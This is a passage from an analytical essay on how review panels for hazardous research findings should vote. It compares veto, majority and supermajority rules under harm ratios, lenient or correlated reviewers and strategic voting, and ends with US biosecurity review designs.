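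Majority rule also limits the damage that one unusual reviewer can do. If one of the nine objects to everything, whether from temperament, excessive fear of blame or a private agenda, a veto panel never releases anything. A majority panel still releases most safe findings, though the share it wrongly blocks rises from 2.0% to 5.6%. If one member instead approves everything, the share of hazardous findings that a majority panel wrongly releases also rises from 2.0% to 5.6%. A veto panel is barely affected by such a member, because the other eight can still block.

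Yes-or-no votes waste information because, as Ben-Yashar and Danziger (2014) pointed out in *When Is Voting Optimal?*, a member who is 99% sure casts the same vote as one who is 51% sure. In their model, the best rule multiplies the odds that each member's evidence supports and compares the product with a threshold set by the stakes. Voting does equally well only under very restrictive conditions.

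Suppose half of all findings are hazardous and three reviewers have independent evidence. Two of them put the chance of a hazard at 45% and approve, while the third puts it at 99% and objects. Majority rule releases the finding, although the combined evidence gives it a 98.5% chance of being hazardous. A veto would have blocked it, but would also have done so if the third reviewer had put the chance at only 51%.

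In practice the loss may be modest. In *The Robust Beauty of Majority Rules in Group Decisions*, Hastie and Kameda compared nine decision rules in simulations and found that majority rule performed about as well as averaging everyone's judgments, which takes far more effort. A study of human judgments confirmed the main results. These findings agree with the small gap between the two methods in the noisy-estimate model.

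### When the harm ratio is uncertain

Condorcet's theorem treats releasing a hazardous finding and blocking a safe one as the same kind of error. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich showed that a simple majority is the best way to count equal votes when safe and hazardous findings are equally common, both errors are equally bad, and reviewers are equally good at judging both kinds of finding. Reviews of hazardous findings rarely meet these conditions. When a wrongful release is much worse than a wrongful block, requiring a supermajority to approve release can be better than requiring either a majority or unanimity.

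A supermajority is also a reasonable choice when nobody knows the harm ratio precisely. The table below shows the total harm that the panel of nine would do over 1,000 findings, 100 of them hazardous. The unit is the harm from one wrongful suppression.

| Harm ratio | Block at 1 objection | Block at 3 | Block at 4 | Block at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 779 | 236 | 80 | 37 |
| 100 | 779 | 239 | 108 | 213 |
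| 1,000 | 779 | 267 | 384 | 1,976 |
| 10,000 | 780 | 549 | 3,143 | 19,599 |

Withholding all 1,000 findings would do 900 units of harm, so a veto panel is only slightly better than releasing nothing. Its one advantage is that its total harm hardly changes as the ratio rises, whereas a majority panel does very little harm at a ratio of 10 and a great deal at 10,000.

If the panel knows only that the ratio is between 10 and 1,000, it should probably choose four objections, which is the two-thirds rule. Across that range, this rule does at most a little more than twice as much harm as the best threshold. A majority rule can do seven times as much harm as the best threshold, and a veto 21 times as much. If the panel thinks a ratio of 10,000 is a real possibility, three objections is safer. Choosing between three and four objections matters much less than avoiding a bad rule at either extreme.

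### What agreement costs

The formula ignores the effort of reaching a decision. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that a group should choose the voting rule that minimises the sum of external costs and decision costs. External costs fall on people who disagree with the group's decision. They shrink as the rule requires more agreement, and reach zero under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision they oppose. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise as the rule becomes stricter. The best rule is the one at which requiring one more vote would increase decision costs by as much as it reduced external costs.

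Under unanimity, the group needs every member's consent to act. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, quote Buchanan and Tullock's warning that voters would gain in proportion to their "stubbornness and apparent unreasonableness". A member of a review panel could use a veto to demand changes to a paper that have little to do with safety.

Hoffer and Niederjohn tested the theory with 17 groups of five people, each of which played nine rounds. At the start of a round, the group decided how many votes, from one to five, a proposal would need. One member then proposed a point on a grid, and the others earned less the further it lay from their own preferred points. The group also paid a fee of $0.50, $1 or $2 for each vote the proposer collected. Members wanted an average of 2.18 votes for a decision when distance reduced their earnings a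 little and the fee was high, compared with 3.66 when distance reduced their earnings a lot and the fee was low, and no group ever chose unanimity.

The groups earned more under rules that required fewer votes, partly because the experiment charged them for every vote. In seven of the 153 rounds, all under rules that required three or four votes, they failed to reach the number they had set and earned nothing. The experiment supports the idea that people accept a stricter rule when a bad decision would harm them more. It provides little evidence about wrongful release, because the players wanted different things and there was no right answer.

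Buchanan and Tullock's argument for unanimity is also weaker when a decision affects outsiders. If all the members of a club agree to a new fee, nobody in the club has been forced to pay it. But when a panel agrees to release a dangerous finding, the people at risk have had no vote. Patients who might have benefited from a finding that one member blocked had no vote either. Unanimity therefore does not eliminate the external costs of a review decision, and the panel still has to weigh the risk of releasing a dangerous finding against the risk of blocking a beneficial one.

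The time and effort needed to reach a decision matter most when delay is harmful, as it can be when a finding would help doctors during an outbreak. If all nine members of a panel must approve a release, all nine must first read the paper. Under a majority rule, the panel can release the finding as soon as five members have approved it.

### Reviewers who lean one way

The reviewers in the panel of nine are as likely to miss a hazard as to raise a false alarm. Many real reviewers lean towards approval or objection, which changes the right threshold even if the harm ratio stays the same.

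*Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* (Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues, 2019) shows how to choose a quorum, the share of votes needed for action. It criticises the usual reading of Condorcet's theorem for giving each member a single accuracy, which hides the difference between misses and false alarms. In a large group, the share of members who raise an alarm settles near the hit rate when there is something to find, and near the false-alarm rate when there is not. A group can therefore distinguish the two situations by using a quorum that lies between the two rates. A simple majority is reliable only if the hit rate is above 50% and the false-alarm rate is below it.

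If reviewers object to 80% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones, the quorum for blocking release should be between 20% and 80% of the panel, or two to seven objections on a panel of nine. A veto requires only one objection in nine, or 11%, which is below the 20% false-alarm rate. The condition applies to large groups and ignores the harm ratio, so it does not rule out a veto on a small panel when the stakes are high.

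Marshall and colleagues simulated a group in which false alarms were penalized ten times as heavily as misses. This made the members sensibly reluctant to raise an alarm, although there was something to find 70% of the time. As the group grew, the accuracy of majority voting fell, settling at 30%, because a majority almost never raised the alarm. When alarms from only 3.5% of the members were enough, accuracy approached 100%.

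Lenient reviewers therefore call for a low blocking threshold. Suppose nine reviewers each object to 60% of hazardous findings and 5% of safe ones. A majority rule releases 27% of the hazardous findings. A threshold of three objections releases 2.5% of them and blocks 0.8% of the safe ones. If one finding in ten is hazardous, a threshold of three is best for harm ratios between about 1 and 27, and a threshold of two is best between 27 and about 760. Above that, a veto is best. With the more balanced reviewers, a veto was best only above a ratio of 147,456.

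Panels of language models have shown this kind of leniency. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models wrote comments on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then judged whether the comments were valid. Human experts checked the comments from six of the models and found about 7.5% of them invalid. Most of the models accepted more than 96% of the valid comments, a very low false-alarm rate, but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones, a very low hit rate.

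In Jain and colleagues' study, a panel of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments by majority vote. When four rejections were enough to reject a comment, the panel caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. Jain and colleagues called this rule a "minority veto", although no single judge can block a comment. The rule also reduced the largest error in estimates of how often each model's comments were valid, from 4.8 percentage points under majority rule to 2.8.

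This is good evidence that a low threshold can repair a shared leniency, but it does not show that four was the right number for avoiding harm. Jain and colleagues chose four because it gave the smallest error in the estimates, where a missed invalid comment can cancel out a rejected valid one, but these errors do not cancel on a release panel. About a quarter of the invalid comments and about 58% of the valid ones drew no objection from any of the 14 judges. Among 1,000 comments, a true veto would therefore catch about 32 more invalid comments than the four-vote rule, but would wrongly reject up to 350 more valid ones. A veto would be worth using if missing an invalid comment did more than about 11 times as much harm as rejecting a valid one. Many hazardous findings could meet that condition, so a veto may well be reasonable with judges this lenient.

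No threshold could have caught the quarter of invalid comments that every judge missed. If the 14 judges had each caught 20% of invalid comments and made independent errors, only about 4% would have got past all of them. Shared errors seem to have persisted in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that a panel of ten language-model judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

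The models in the study left out 9.7% of their verdicts or gave them in an unusable form. Before the researchers repaired some of this data, the largest error under majority rule was 14.8 percentage points. Missing verdicts also worsened the results of a rule that required ten of the 14 judges to call a comment valid, because the rule treated each missing verdict as a rejection. They hardly affected the minority-veto rule, which counted only actual rejections. A release panel with frequent absences would likewise do better to count objections than to require a fixed number of approvals.

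To choose the threshold of four, Jain and colleagues needed comments that people had already checked, and checking the output of five of the six models took about 200 hours. They also used the same kind of data to estimate each judge's accuracy and correct for it, which reduced the largest error to 1.2 percentage points. Few release panels could do this, since they seldom learn whether a finding they suppressed would have caused harm. Panels could still test their reviewers on old cases with known outcomes, and lower the threshold if the reviewers miss many of the dangerous ones.

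A panel needs a higher threshold for blocking release when its reviewers lean towards objecting, and high stakes can make them lean that way. If a wrongful release would be terrible, a conscientious reviewer may object to any finding with even a small chance of being hazardous. If the panel has also lowered its threshold because of the stakes, it counts the stakes twice.

This example uses the original nine reviewers, a harm ratio of 100, and evidence with normally distributed errors. If each reviewer objects only when the evidence looks more like that of a hazardous finding than a safe one, the best threshold is four objections, which wrongly blocks 8.6% of safe findings. If reviewers also account for the harm ratio, they object whenever the chance of a hazard is above about 1%. Each reviewer's hit rate then rises to 99%, but their false-alarm rate rises to 72%, so a threshold of four blocks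 98% of safe findings.

The best threshold for these cautious reviewers is eight objections out of nine. Even then, the panel blocks 24% of safe findings and releases 0.5% of hazardous ones, making both errors more often than the first panel did with a threshold of four. An objection carries little information when nearly every reviewer objects to nearly every finding. A panel that uses a low threshold should therefore ask its members to judge the evidence, and let the threshold account for the stakes.

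## Panel size, shared errors and who sits on the panel

An institution worried about hazardous findings may enlarge its review panel. Whether this helps depends on the voting rule and on whether the new members make different mistakes from the old ones.

### What another reviewer adds

Under a veto rule, each new reviewer makes wrongful suppression more likely. A new reviewer with a 20% false-alarm rate blocks a fifth of the safe findings that every other member would have approved. Under majority rule, a mistaken objection blocks a safe finding only if enough other reviewers make the same mistake. The table assumes independent reviewers who each object to 80% of hazardous findings and 20% of safe ones.

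| Panel size | Veto: safe findings blocked | Veto: hazardous findings released | Majority: rate of each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 67% | 0.03% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 87% | 0.00005% | 2.0% |
| 15 | 96% | almost 0% | 0.4% |

A majority panel releases fewer hazardous findings and also blocks fewer safe ones only when it grows by two members at a time. Adding a tenth member to a panel of nine makes a tie possible, and a tie blocks release. The panel of ten releases fewer hazardous findings than the panel of nine (0.6% instead of 2.0%) but blocks more safe ones (3.3% instead of 2.0%). With an eleventh member, both rates are 1.2%, lower than with nine.

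Enlarging a panel that decides by majority vote also does harm if its reviewers usually miss the danger. When each reviewer misses 60% of hazards, a majority vote of nine misses 73%. Even new members who do better than chance can weaken a panel if they are much less skilled than the existing ones. If two reviewers who are each right 60% of the time join one who is right 90% of the time, the majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time.

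### When reviewers share a mistake

All these figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. Real reviewers have often read the same papers, trained in similar departments and heard the same briefing. Suppose that in half of cases, nine reviewers all follow a shared briefing, which is right 80% of the time. In the other half, they judge independently, as before.

| How the nine reviewers judge | Veto: safe findings blocked | Veto: hazardous findings released | Majority: rate of each error |
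|---|---|---|---|
| Always independently | 87% | 0.00005% | 2% |
| Half the time from a common briefing | 53% | 10% | 11% |
| Always from a common briefing | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Shared errors make a veto panel block fewer safe findings, because nine people who make the same mistake raise one false alarm instead of several. But shared errors also remove most of the protection that could justify a veto. The independent panel releases about one in two million hazardous findings, while the panel with the common briefing releases one in ten, because nobody objects when the danger is missing from the briefing. With the common briefing, a veto stops only one more in every hundred hazardous findings than a majority rule does, and it still blocks 42 more in every hundred safe ones.

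In this model, if one finding in ten is hazardous, a finding that all nine reviewers approve has a 2.3% chance of being hazardous, but if eight approve and one objects, the chance is about one in 147,000. A split vote can happen only when the reviewers have judged independently, and in that case eight approvals are strong evidence of safety. Pivato (2016), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, reports a similar result by Shapley and Grofman from 1984. With some patterns of correlation, a rule under which an extra vote can count against an option is more reliable than majority rule. No real panel would reject a finding because every reviewer approved it, but a panel whose members all relied on a single briefing should treat their unanimous approval as one opinion.

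In 1992, Krishna Ladha showed that the majority in a large group is still almost certain to be right, as in Condorcet's jury theorem, if the average correlation between voters is small enough. Pivato extended this to many other voting rules, provided that the average correlation shrinks as the group grows. The panel with the common briefing does not meet this condition, because the correlation between any two reviewers' votes stays at 0.5 however many people join. Its majority's error rate therefore never falls below 10%. Kaniovski (2008) found that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can make it less accurate until the jury reaches a certain size.

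Adding reviewers cannot correct for misleading evidence that they all share, even if each interprets it independently. Dietrich and List (2002) showed this in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. As the jury in their model grows, its majority verdict approaches that of an ideal interpreter, who is still wrong when the evidence is misleading. Suppose the file on a finding is misleading 10% of the time, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of reading it as the ideal interpreter would. A majority vote of nine reviewers is then right 88% of the time, and adding more reviewers cannot raise this above 90%. Dietrich and List noted that the shared evidence can include the jury's own deliberations, so the limit also applies to panels that discuss the case.

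A second source of evidence can therefore reduce errors more than several extra reviewers. If nine reviewers always follow one briefing that is wrong 20% of the time, their vote is wrong 20% of the time. If they split into three equal groups, each following its own independently prepared briefing with the same error rate, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time.

### How much experts disagree

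Experts who rate the same biological risks often disagree, which they would rarely do if they shared all their errors. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students to assess up to four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project, and their ratings of some projects covered four points of a five-point risk scale. On average, two experts who assessed the same project agreed about only five of eight possible safety measures. When asked what share of current synthetic biology could be dual-use research of concern, the experts gave answers ranging from 3% to 100%. The study found no evidence that experts' risk ratings varied less than students'.

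The experts all agreed that two of the projects should continue. Two out of eight supported stopping a third, on crop protection, and one out of eight supported stopping the fourth, on making a psychedelic drug for research. The table shows what would happen if five-member panels drew their members at random from a large population of experts with the same split of views, and everyone who supported stopping a project objected to it.

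| | Crop project | Drug project |
|---|---|---|
| Veto panel stops the project | 76% | 49% |
| Majority panel stops the project | 10% | 1.6% |
| Two veto panels reach opposite decisions | 36% | 50% |
| Two majority panels reach opposite decisions | 19% | 3% |

A veto rule therefore makes decisions both stricter and less consistent between institutions, because the outcome depends heavily on whether a panel happens to include one of the doubters. These figures are rough. They rest on eight opinions per project, and Greene and colleagues counted an expert as supporting a measure if they thought the team should "seriously consider" it, which is weaker than a formal objection. The researchers had also chosen borderline projects, and the experts could not discuss them with one another or question the teams.

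Greene and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same numbers. They worried that a panel of five might never hear an argument that many experts take seriously, because it has a 24% chance of including nobody who would stop the crop project and a 51% chance of including nobody who would stop the drug project. With nine members, the chances fall to 8% and 30%. A larger panel is more likely to hear a minority view, and it need not block more safe findings if the institution also raises the threshold for blocking.

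Reviewers sometimes disagree on principle, and this kind of disagreement does not average out like random error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses in mental-health safety tests. They disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, which the paper attributes to their different clinical frameworks. Only about 27% of the variation in individual ratings reflected real differences between the responses. This was a small study in another field, but reviewers of hazardous findings may also apply different standards to the same facts, and adding more reviewers will not settle which standard is right.

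### When a lone objection should prevail

On the panel of nine independent reviewers, a lone objection is almost certainly a false alarm, but it may not be if only a specialist can recognise the danger.

Suppose that five reviewers come from different fields and mostly recognise hazards in their own. Each objects to 20% of hazardous findings and 1% of safe ones, and one finding in ten is hazardous, so the odds of a hazard start at 1 to 9. One objection multiplies these odds by 0.2/0.01, or 20. Each of the four approvals multiplies them by 0.8/0.99, or 0.808. An approval lowers the odds only slightly because the colleague would probably have missed the hazard anyway. The odds after the vote are

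(1/9) × 20 × 0.808^4 ≈ 0.95.

The finding is now almost as likely to be hazardous as safe. Blocking it is the better choice if a wrongful release does more than 1.06 times as much harm as a wrongful suppression. If exactly one of the five could recognise each hazard, and always did, the odds that the finding was hazardous would be 20 to 9, and the case for blocking would be stronger.

A veto rule suits this panel. It blocks 4.9% of safe findings and releases 33% of hazardous ones, whereas a majority rule would release 94% of the hazardous ones.

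A lone objection deserves much less weight if it comes from someone who objects often. Suppose the objector is instead a reviewer who objects to 60% of hazardous findings and 40% of safe ones. This reviewer catches three times as many hazards as the specialist, but if the same four colleagues approve, the objection should prevail only when the harm ratio is above 14. As the table shows, the weight of an objection depends on the objector's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate.

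| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | An objection multiplies the odds of a hazard by | An approval multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 |
| Specialist | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Frequent objector | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |

A panel seldom knows these rates, but it can ask for reasons. Greene and colleagues recommended that assessment forms require reviewers to describe the specific harm they fear and how it might come about. A specialist who has noticed a real hazard can usually do this, at least to colleagues who are allowed to hear it, while someone with a general unease about the field will find it harder.

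Experiments on committees also suggest that a veto is most useful when an informed member holds it. Ou and Sawler, in *Informed Empowerment in Committee Voting*, argue that giving such a member formal authority helps most when the rest of the committee knows little. They expected women to put more effort into gathering information than men would. In their experiments, committees with only one woman did better when she held the veto than when a man did. They attributed this partly to women using the veto more effectively. The committee members were anonymous and shared a goal, so the results provide little evidence about reviewers with reputations to protect or competing interests.

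### Weighting votes by track record

If reviewers differ in skill, counting their votes equally wastes information. The best weights come from the threshold formula, with each reviewer's own hit rate *h*ᵢ and false-alarm rate *f*ᵢ in place of the common ones. Because the reviewers judge independently, the effects of their votes on the odds multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The panel should block when

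ln[*Rπ*/(1 − *π*)] + Σ ln(*h*ᵢ/*f*ᵢ) > Σ ln[(1 − *f*ᵢ)/(1 − *h*ᵢ)].

The sum on the left covers the reviewers who object, and the sum on the right covers those who approve. If a reviewer is equally accurate on hazardous and safe findings, and is right with probability *p*, their objection or approval has a weight of ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. That is 2.20 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. When the first term is zero, so that neither the stakes nor the prior odds favour one side, one reviewer who is right 90% of the time should outvote five who are right 60% of the time.

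For other reviewers, an objection and an approval need different weights. The specialist's objection has a weight of 3.0, about twice the generalist's, but the specialist's approval has a weight of only 0.21, less than a sixth of the generalist's. An institution that gave the specialist two votes on everything would weight the specialist's objections about right but give the approvals far too much weight.

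To use these weights, a panel needs to know how often each member has been right, but review bodies have few cases to learn from. Rappert (2014) collected the figures then available in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* The American Society for Microbiology's journals gave extra biosecurity review to only three manuscripts in a sample of 16,000. Nature's publisher identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific merit.

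If one reviewer had voted on all 28 papers that Nature's publisher identified, and a tenth of them were hazardous, the reviewer would have judged about three hazardous papers in four years. That is far too few to tell whether the reviewer catches 80% of hazardous papers or 50%.

The cases that do exist are also hard to score, since a panel seldom learns what would have happened if it had decided the other way. Rappert noted a lack of information about the outcomes of reviews. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) made a more basic point in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, which is that analysing the security risk of research requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security and how far legitimate research is at risk of misuse, and both are very uncertain.

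Weighting reviewers' votes badly can cause more errors than weighting them equally. If five reviewers are each independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote with equal weights is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the panel mistakenly thinks one of them is exceptional and lets that person decide, it is wrong 20% of the time. Until a panel has tested its members on cases with agreed answers, equal votes are probably safer, with extra attention to objections from people who rarely object and who work in the relevant field.

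### The errors of different professions

Choosing members from different fields is a cruder way to use expertise, but it does not require a track record. It also reduces shared errors, since people with different training are less likely to miss the same thing.

Life scientists can best judge whether a method works and how much it adds to published knowledge, but they usually know less about who might misuse it. The International Security policy brief *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* argues that many American threat assessments put too much emphasis on narrow technical details and too little on the social and scientific factors that affect terrorist threats. Reviewers relying on such an assessment may block a finding because misuse is technically possible, even though no hostile group has the skill to attempt it, or release one because they do not know that a capable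 group exists.

Security experts can supply some of this knowledge, but they may misjudge what is feasible in a laboratory or overlook what a result would do for vaccine research. According to *International Security*, intelligence analysts who work on biological threats have only limited, ad hoc relationships with science advisers. An article from the American broadcaster PRI (2016) criticised the 2012 H5N1 review for involving the intelligence agencies late, and also called for social scientists who study terrorists' intentions, motivations and capabilities.

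The public-health users of a finding, such as vaccine developers and officials who track outbreaks, are the people most likely to notice what would be lost by suppressing it. A panel without them may underestimate the benefit of release and block too much. If these users err, they will probably overrate a finding that would help their work, or dismiss its risks. Greene and colleagues looked for the second tendency, but people who were more excited about a project, or who rated its benefits more highly, did not rate its risks significantly lower. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest effect.

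Lay members can seldom judge how likely misuse is, but the harm ratio is partly a value judgment, and scientific training gives no special authority on values. Greene and colleagues argued that decisions about dual-use research should reflect the public's risk tolerance, because the public bears the risk. Lay members may therefore contribute more by helping to set the threshold in advance than by voting on each paper.

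Less experienced reviewers may also be more cautious. The synthetic-biology students in the study rated the projects about 0.6 points riskier than the experts did, and recommended an average of 3.6 safety measures per project, compared with the experts' 2.4. These students are not ordinary citizens, but the difference is a reason to be wary of giving every non-specialist a veto.

### Conflicts of interest on both sides

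Most conflict-of-interest rules aim at people who would gain from approval, such as the authors, their collaborators and anyone who shares their funding, but people can also gain from refusal. A competitor may want to delay a rival's paper, and an official may expect more blame for a dangerous publication than for a lost benefit that nobody notices.

The voting rule determines which conflict of interest does more damage. Under a veto rule, a single member can block a finding but cannot force its release. Under majority rule, votes to block and votes to release count equally, so opposite conflicts largely cancel out. If one of the nine independent reviewers always objects and another always approves, the other seven decide by majority, and each error rate rises only from 2.0% to 3.3%.

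Strictly excluding experts with conflicts of interest may remove the panel's only chance of noticing a hazard, because the specialist who can recognise it often works on similar research. A panel can reduce this risk by letting these experts give evidence and answer questions but not vote.

### Two American designs

The United States Government policy of July 2026 and the U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (S. 854, 2025) distribute seats differently. The policy describes the review entity that each institution must create, while the bill, which a Senate committee sent to the full chamber in September 2025, would create one national Life Sciences Research Security Board. Both bodies review research proposals rather than finished papers.

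| | Institutional review entity | Life Sciences Research Security Board |
|---|---|---|
| Size | At least five | Nine |
| Life scientists | All five required members must have life-science expertise | Six, including the executive director, who chairs the board |
| National security experts | None required | Two |
| Biosafety experts | Encouraged, from the institution's biosafety committee | One |
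| Members of the local community | Encouraged | No reserved seat |
| Public-health users | No reserved seat | No reserved seat |
| Who chooses the members | The institution | The President |

An institution can thus meet the policy's requirements with five biologists from similar backgrounds. At a later stage, the independent federal body must draw on a wider range of fields, including clinical medicine, national security, ethics and public-health preparedness. But the policy does not set the number of seats for each field.

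The Senate's board is more varied, but six of its nine members are life scientists, and it decides by majority vote. If those six follow a common view half the time, as the panel with the common briefing does, the board's rate of each error is 11%. The rate is the same when all nine members share the view, because six votes are enough for a majority. With only four life scientists in the bloc and five independent members, the rate would be 7.7%. These figures assume that all the members are equally skilled, which is unlikely on technical questions. The single biosafety expert may also be the specialist whose lone objection is right, and would have to persuade four colleagues for that objection to have any effect.

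The policy bars reviewers with conflicts of interest but does not define a conflict, so it is unclear whether a reviewer has one merely because their employer would receive the grant.

The bill bars anyone who has worked for the federal government in the past three years from joining the board. At most four members at a time, one short of a majority on a full board, may be current or former employees or subcontractors of five named bodies: the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Energy, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. The list includes both security agencies and a major funder of research on pathogens, so the cap covers conflicts of interest on both the security and the research side.

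Under the bill, taking part in high-risk research counts as a potential conflict. Members must disclose it, and the Office of Government Ethics then decides whether it is an actual conflict. If it is, the board may exclude the member from the relevant discussions and the decision. The other members could then lose the advice of the colleague who knows the work best.

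## How reviewers vote differently under different rules

The error rates for panels of different sizes and compositions are based on the assumption that each reviewer objects whenever their own evidence looks worrying. Reviewers vote differently if they make the correction that Bostrom and colleagues described, by judging a finding as if all their colleagues had approved it. A model of jury voting shows how a panel of such reviewers would vote.

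### Why a worried reviewer might approve

Suppose five reviewers each receive a private signal about a finding, either reassuring or worrying, and each signal is right 80% of the time. Half of the findings are hazardous, releasing a hazardous finding does as much harm as withholding a safe one, and a finding is released only if all five reviewers approve. Suppose for now that everyone votes according to their signal.

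One reviewer has a worrying signal. Her vote matters only if the other four approve, which means four reassuring signals against her worrying one. Each reassuring signal multiplies the odds that the finding is safe by 4, and each worrying signal divides them by 4. In that case the odds are 64 to 1 that it is safe, so she should approve.

But her colleagues can reason in the same way. If they all approve regardless of their signals, she learns nothing from their approvals. Based on her own signal alone, the finding is four times as likely to be hazardous as safe, so she should object. The group therefore cannot settle on either always objecting when worried or never objecting.

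Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, found an equilibrium for such a group by modeling juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. For a review panel, convicting corresponds to releasing a finding, a guilty defendant to a safe finding, and an innocent defendant to a hazardous one. In their equilibrium, reviewers with reassuring signals always approve. Reviewers with worrying signals approve some of the time, at a rate where none of them could improve the expected result by voting differently.

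Let *n* be the number of reviewers, *p* the accuracy of their signals, *R* the harm ratio and *a* the chance that a worried reviewer approves. Any one reviewer approves a safe finding with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*a*, and a hazardous one with probability (1 − *p*) + *pa*. If half of all findings are hazardous, a worried reviewer is indifferent between her two votes when the odds of safety, given her own signal and *n* − 1 approvals, equal *R*:

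[(1 − *p*)/*p*] · {[*p* + (1 − *p*)*a*]/[(1 − *p*) + *pa*]}^(*n* − 1) = *R*.

Solving for *a* gives

*a* = [*p* − *K*(1 − *p*)]/[*Kp* − (1 − *p*)], where *K* = [*Rp*/(1 − *p*)]^(1/(*n* − 1)).

When this value is negative, worried reviewers always object. For the panel of five with equal harms, *K* is the fourth root of 4 (about 1.41), and a worried reviewer approves about 56% of the time.

| How five reviewers decide | Safe findings wrongly blocked | Hazardous findings wrongly released |
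|---|---|---|
| Veto, everyone follows their own signal | 67% | 0.03% |
| Veto, worried reviewers approve 56% of the time | 37% | 11% |
| Majority, everyone follows their own signal | 6% | 6% |

The veto panel now releases about 63% of safe findings, up from 33%, but it also releases one hazardous finding in nine. A majority panel is less likely to withhold a safe finding or release a hazardous one. A reviewer's vote on that panel matters only when the other four split two against two. Those four signals then cancel out, so each reviewer does best by following their own signal.

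A veto panel of strategic reviewers releases more hazardous findings as it grows. A panel of nine releases 13% of them, and the figure approaches 16% as more reviewers join, while the share of safe findings it blocks stays at about 37%. Under majority rule, both error rates shrink towards zero as the panel grows. A veto releases fewer hazardous findings than majority rule only when the panel is very small. With three strategic reviewers, a veto releases 7.9% of hazardous findings, compared with 10.4% under majority rule, but it blocks more than three times as many safe ones.

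### When the stakes are higher

Worried reviewers become less willing to approve as the harm ratio rises. In the table, the veto panel of five stays the same and only the ratio changes.

| Harm ratio | Chance that a worried reviewer approves | Safe findings wrongly blocked | Hazardous findings wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 37% | 11% |
| 10 | 16% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 64 or more | 0% | 67% | 0.03% |

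From a ratio of 64 upwards, every worried reviewer objects, as the institution presumably intended. A veto is also the best threshold for this panel above that ratio, because both results depend on whether one worrying signal should outweigh four reassuring ones. (The earlier figure for five reviewers, 576, is nine times as high because it assumed that only one finding in ten was hazardous.) Rational reviewers therefore object whenever they are worried if a veto is the right rule, and sometimes hold back if it is too strict.

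Changing the rule reduces harm more than voting strategically under it. At a ratio of 10, the best threshold for this panel is two objections. The panel would then block 26% of safe findings and release 0.7% of hazardous ones, doing about half as much total harm as the strategic veto panel, and no member would have a reason to vote against their own signal.

These calculations assume that the reviewers and the institution agree on the harm ratio. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, studied what happens when they do not. In an example with nine voters, three favourable signals are enough to persuade the voters to act, but the institution wants five. Suppose a review panel is in the same position and the institution requires five approvals for release. A worried reviewer's vote matters only when exactly four of her colleagues approve. If they voted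 honestly, there are four reassuring signals, which is enough for her, so she approves despite her own worry, and five approvals no longer mean five reassuring signals.

Kattwinkel and Winter proved that if the institution's cut-off differs from the voters', it cannot get the decisions it would make with all the evidence. Its best rule can be one under which the panel releases a finding only if the number of approvals is neither too low nor too high. A worried reviewer who approves anyway then risks pushing the count over the upper limit, which gives her a reason to vote honestly. The rule resembles one in the Talmud, under which a court acquitted a defendant in a death-penalty case if it unanimously found him guilty.

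Few institutions would withhold a finding because everyone approved it, but the result still qualifies the advice that reviewers should judge only the evidence and let the threshold account for the stakes. Reviewers who think the threshold is too strict have a reason to approve findings more readily than the evidence warrants, so an institution needs to persuade them that its harm ratio is reasonable before they vote. Requiring more approvals cannot fully restrain a panel that is too eager to publish.

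### Deadlock and discussion

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, reviewers vote simultaneously without talking to one another. They have the same goals, know how accurate everyone's signals are, and expect each other to reason equally carefully. Changing these assumptions can change the result.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) made two changes that Coughlan thought brought the model closer to real juries. One was to allow mistrials. In 49 American states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, a rule that Povilonis (2026) calls "symmetrical unanimity". If the jurors disagree, the result is a hung jury. Under this rule, a juror's vote can change the outcome when all the others want to convict or when all the others want to acquit.

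The panel of five shows why this encourages honest voting. Suppose the panel must be unanimous either to release a finding or to withhold it, and the other four reviewers follow their signals. To a reviewer with a worrying signal, the chance that all four colleagues will object is about 33%, and the chance that all four will approve is about 8%. If she approves against her signal, she is four times as likely to prevent a correct refusal as to bring about a correct release, so she should vote honestly. Coughlan identified general conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium, and showed that in such an equilibrium unanimity makes fewer errors than any other rule.

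Coughlan's argument does not cover most review panels with vetoes, because they have no equivalent of a hung jury. If approval is not unanimous, the finding stays private. The argument would apply to an institution that treated a split vote as undecided and sent the finding to a new panel.

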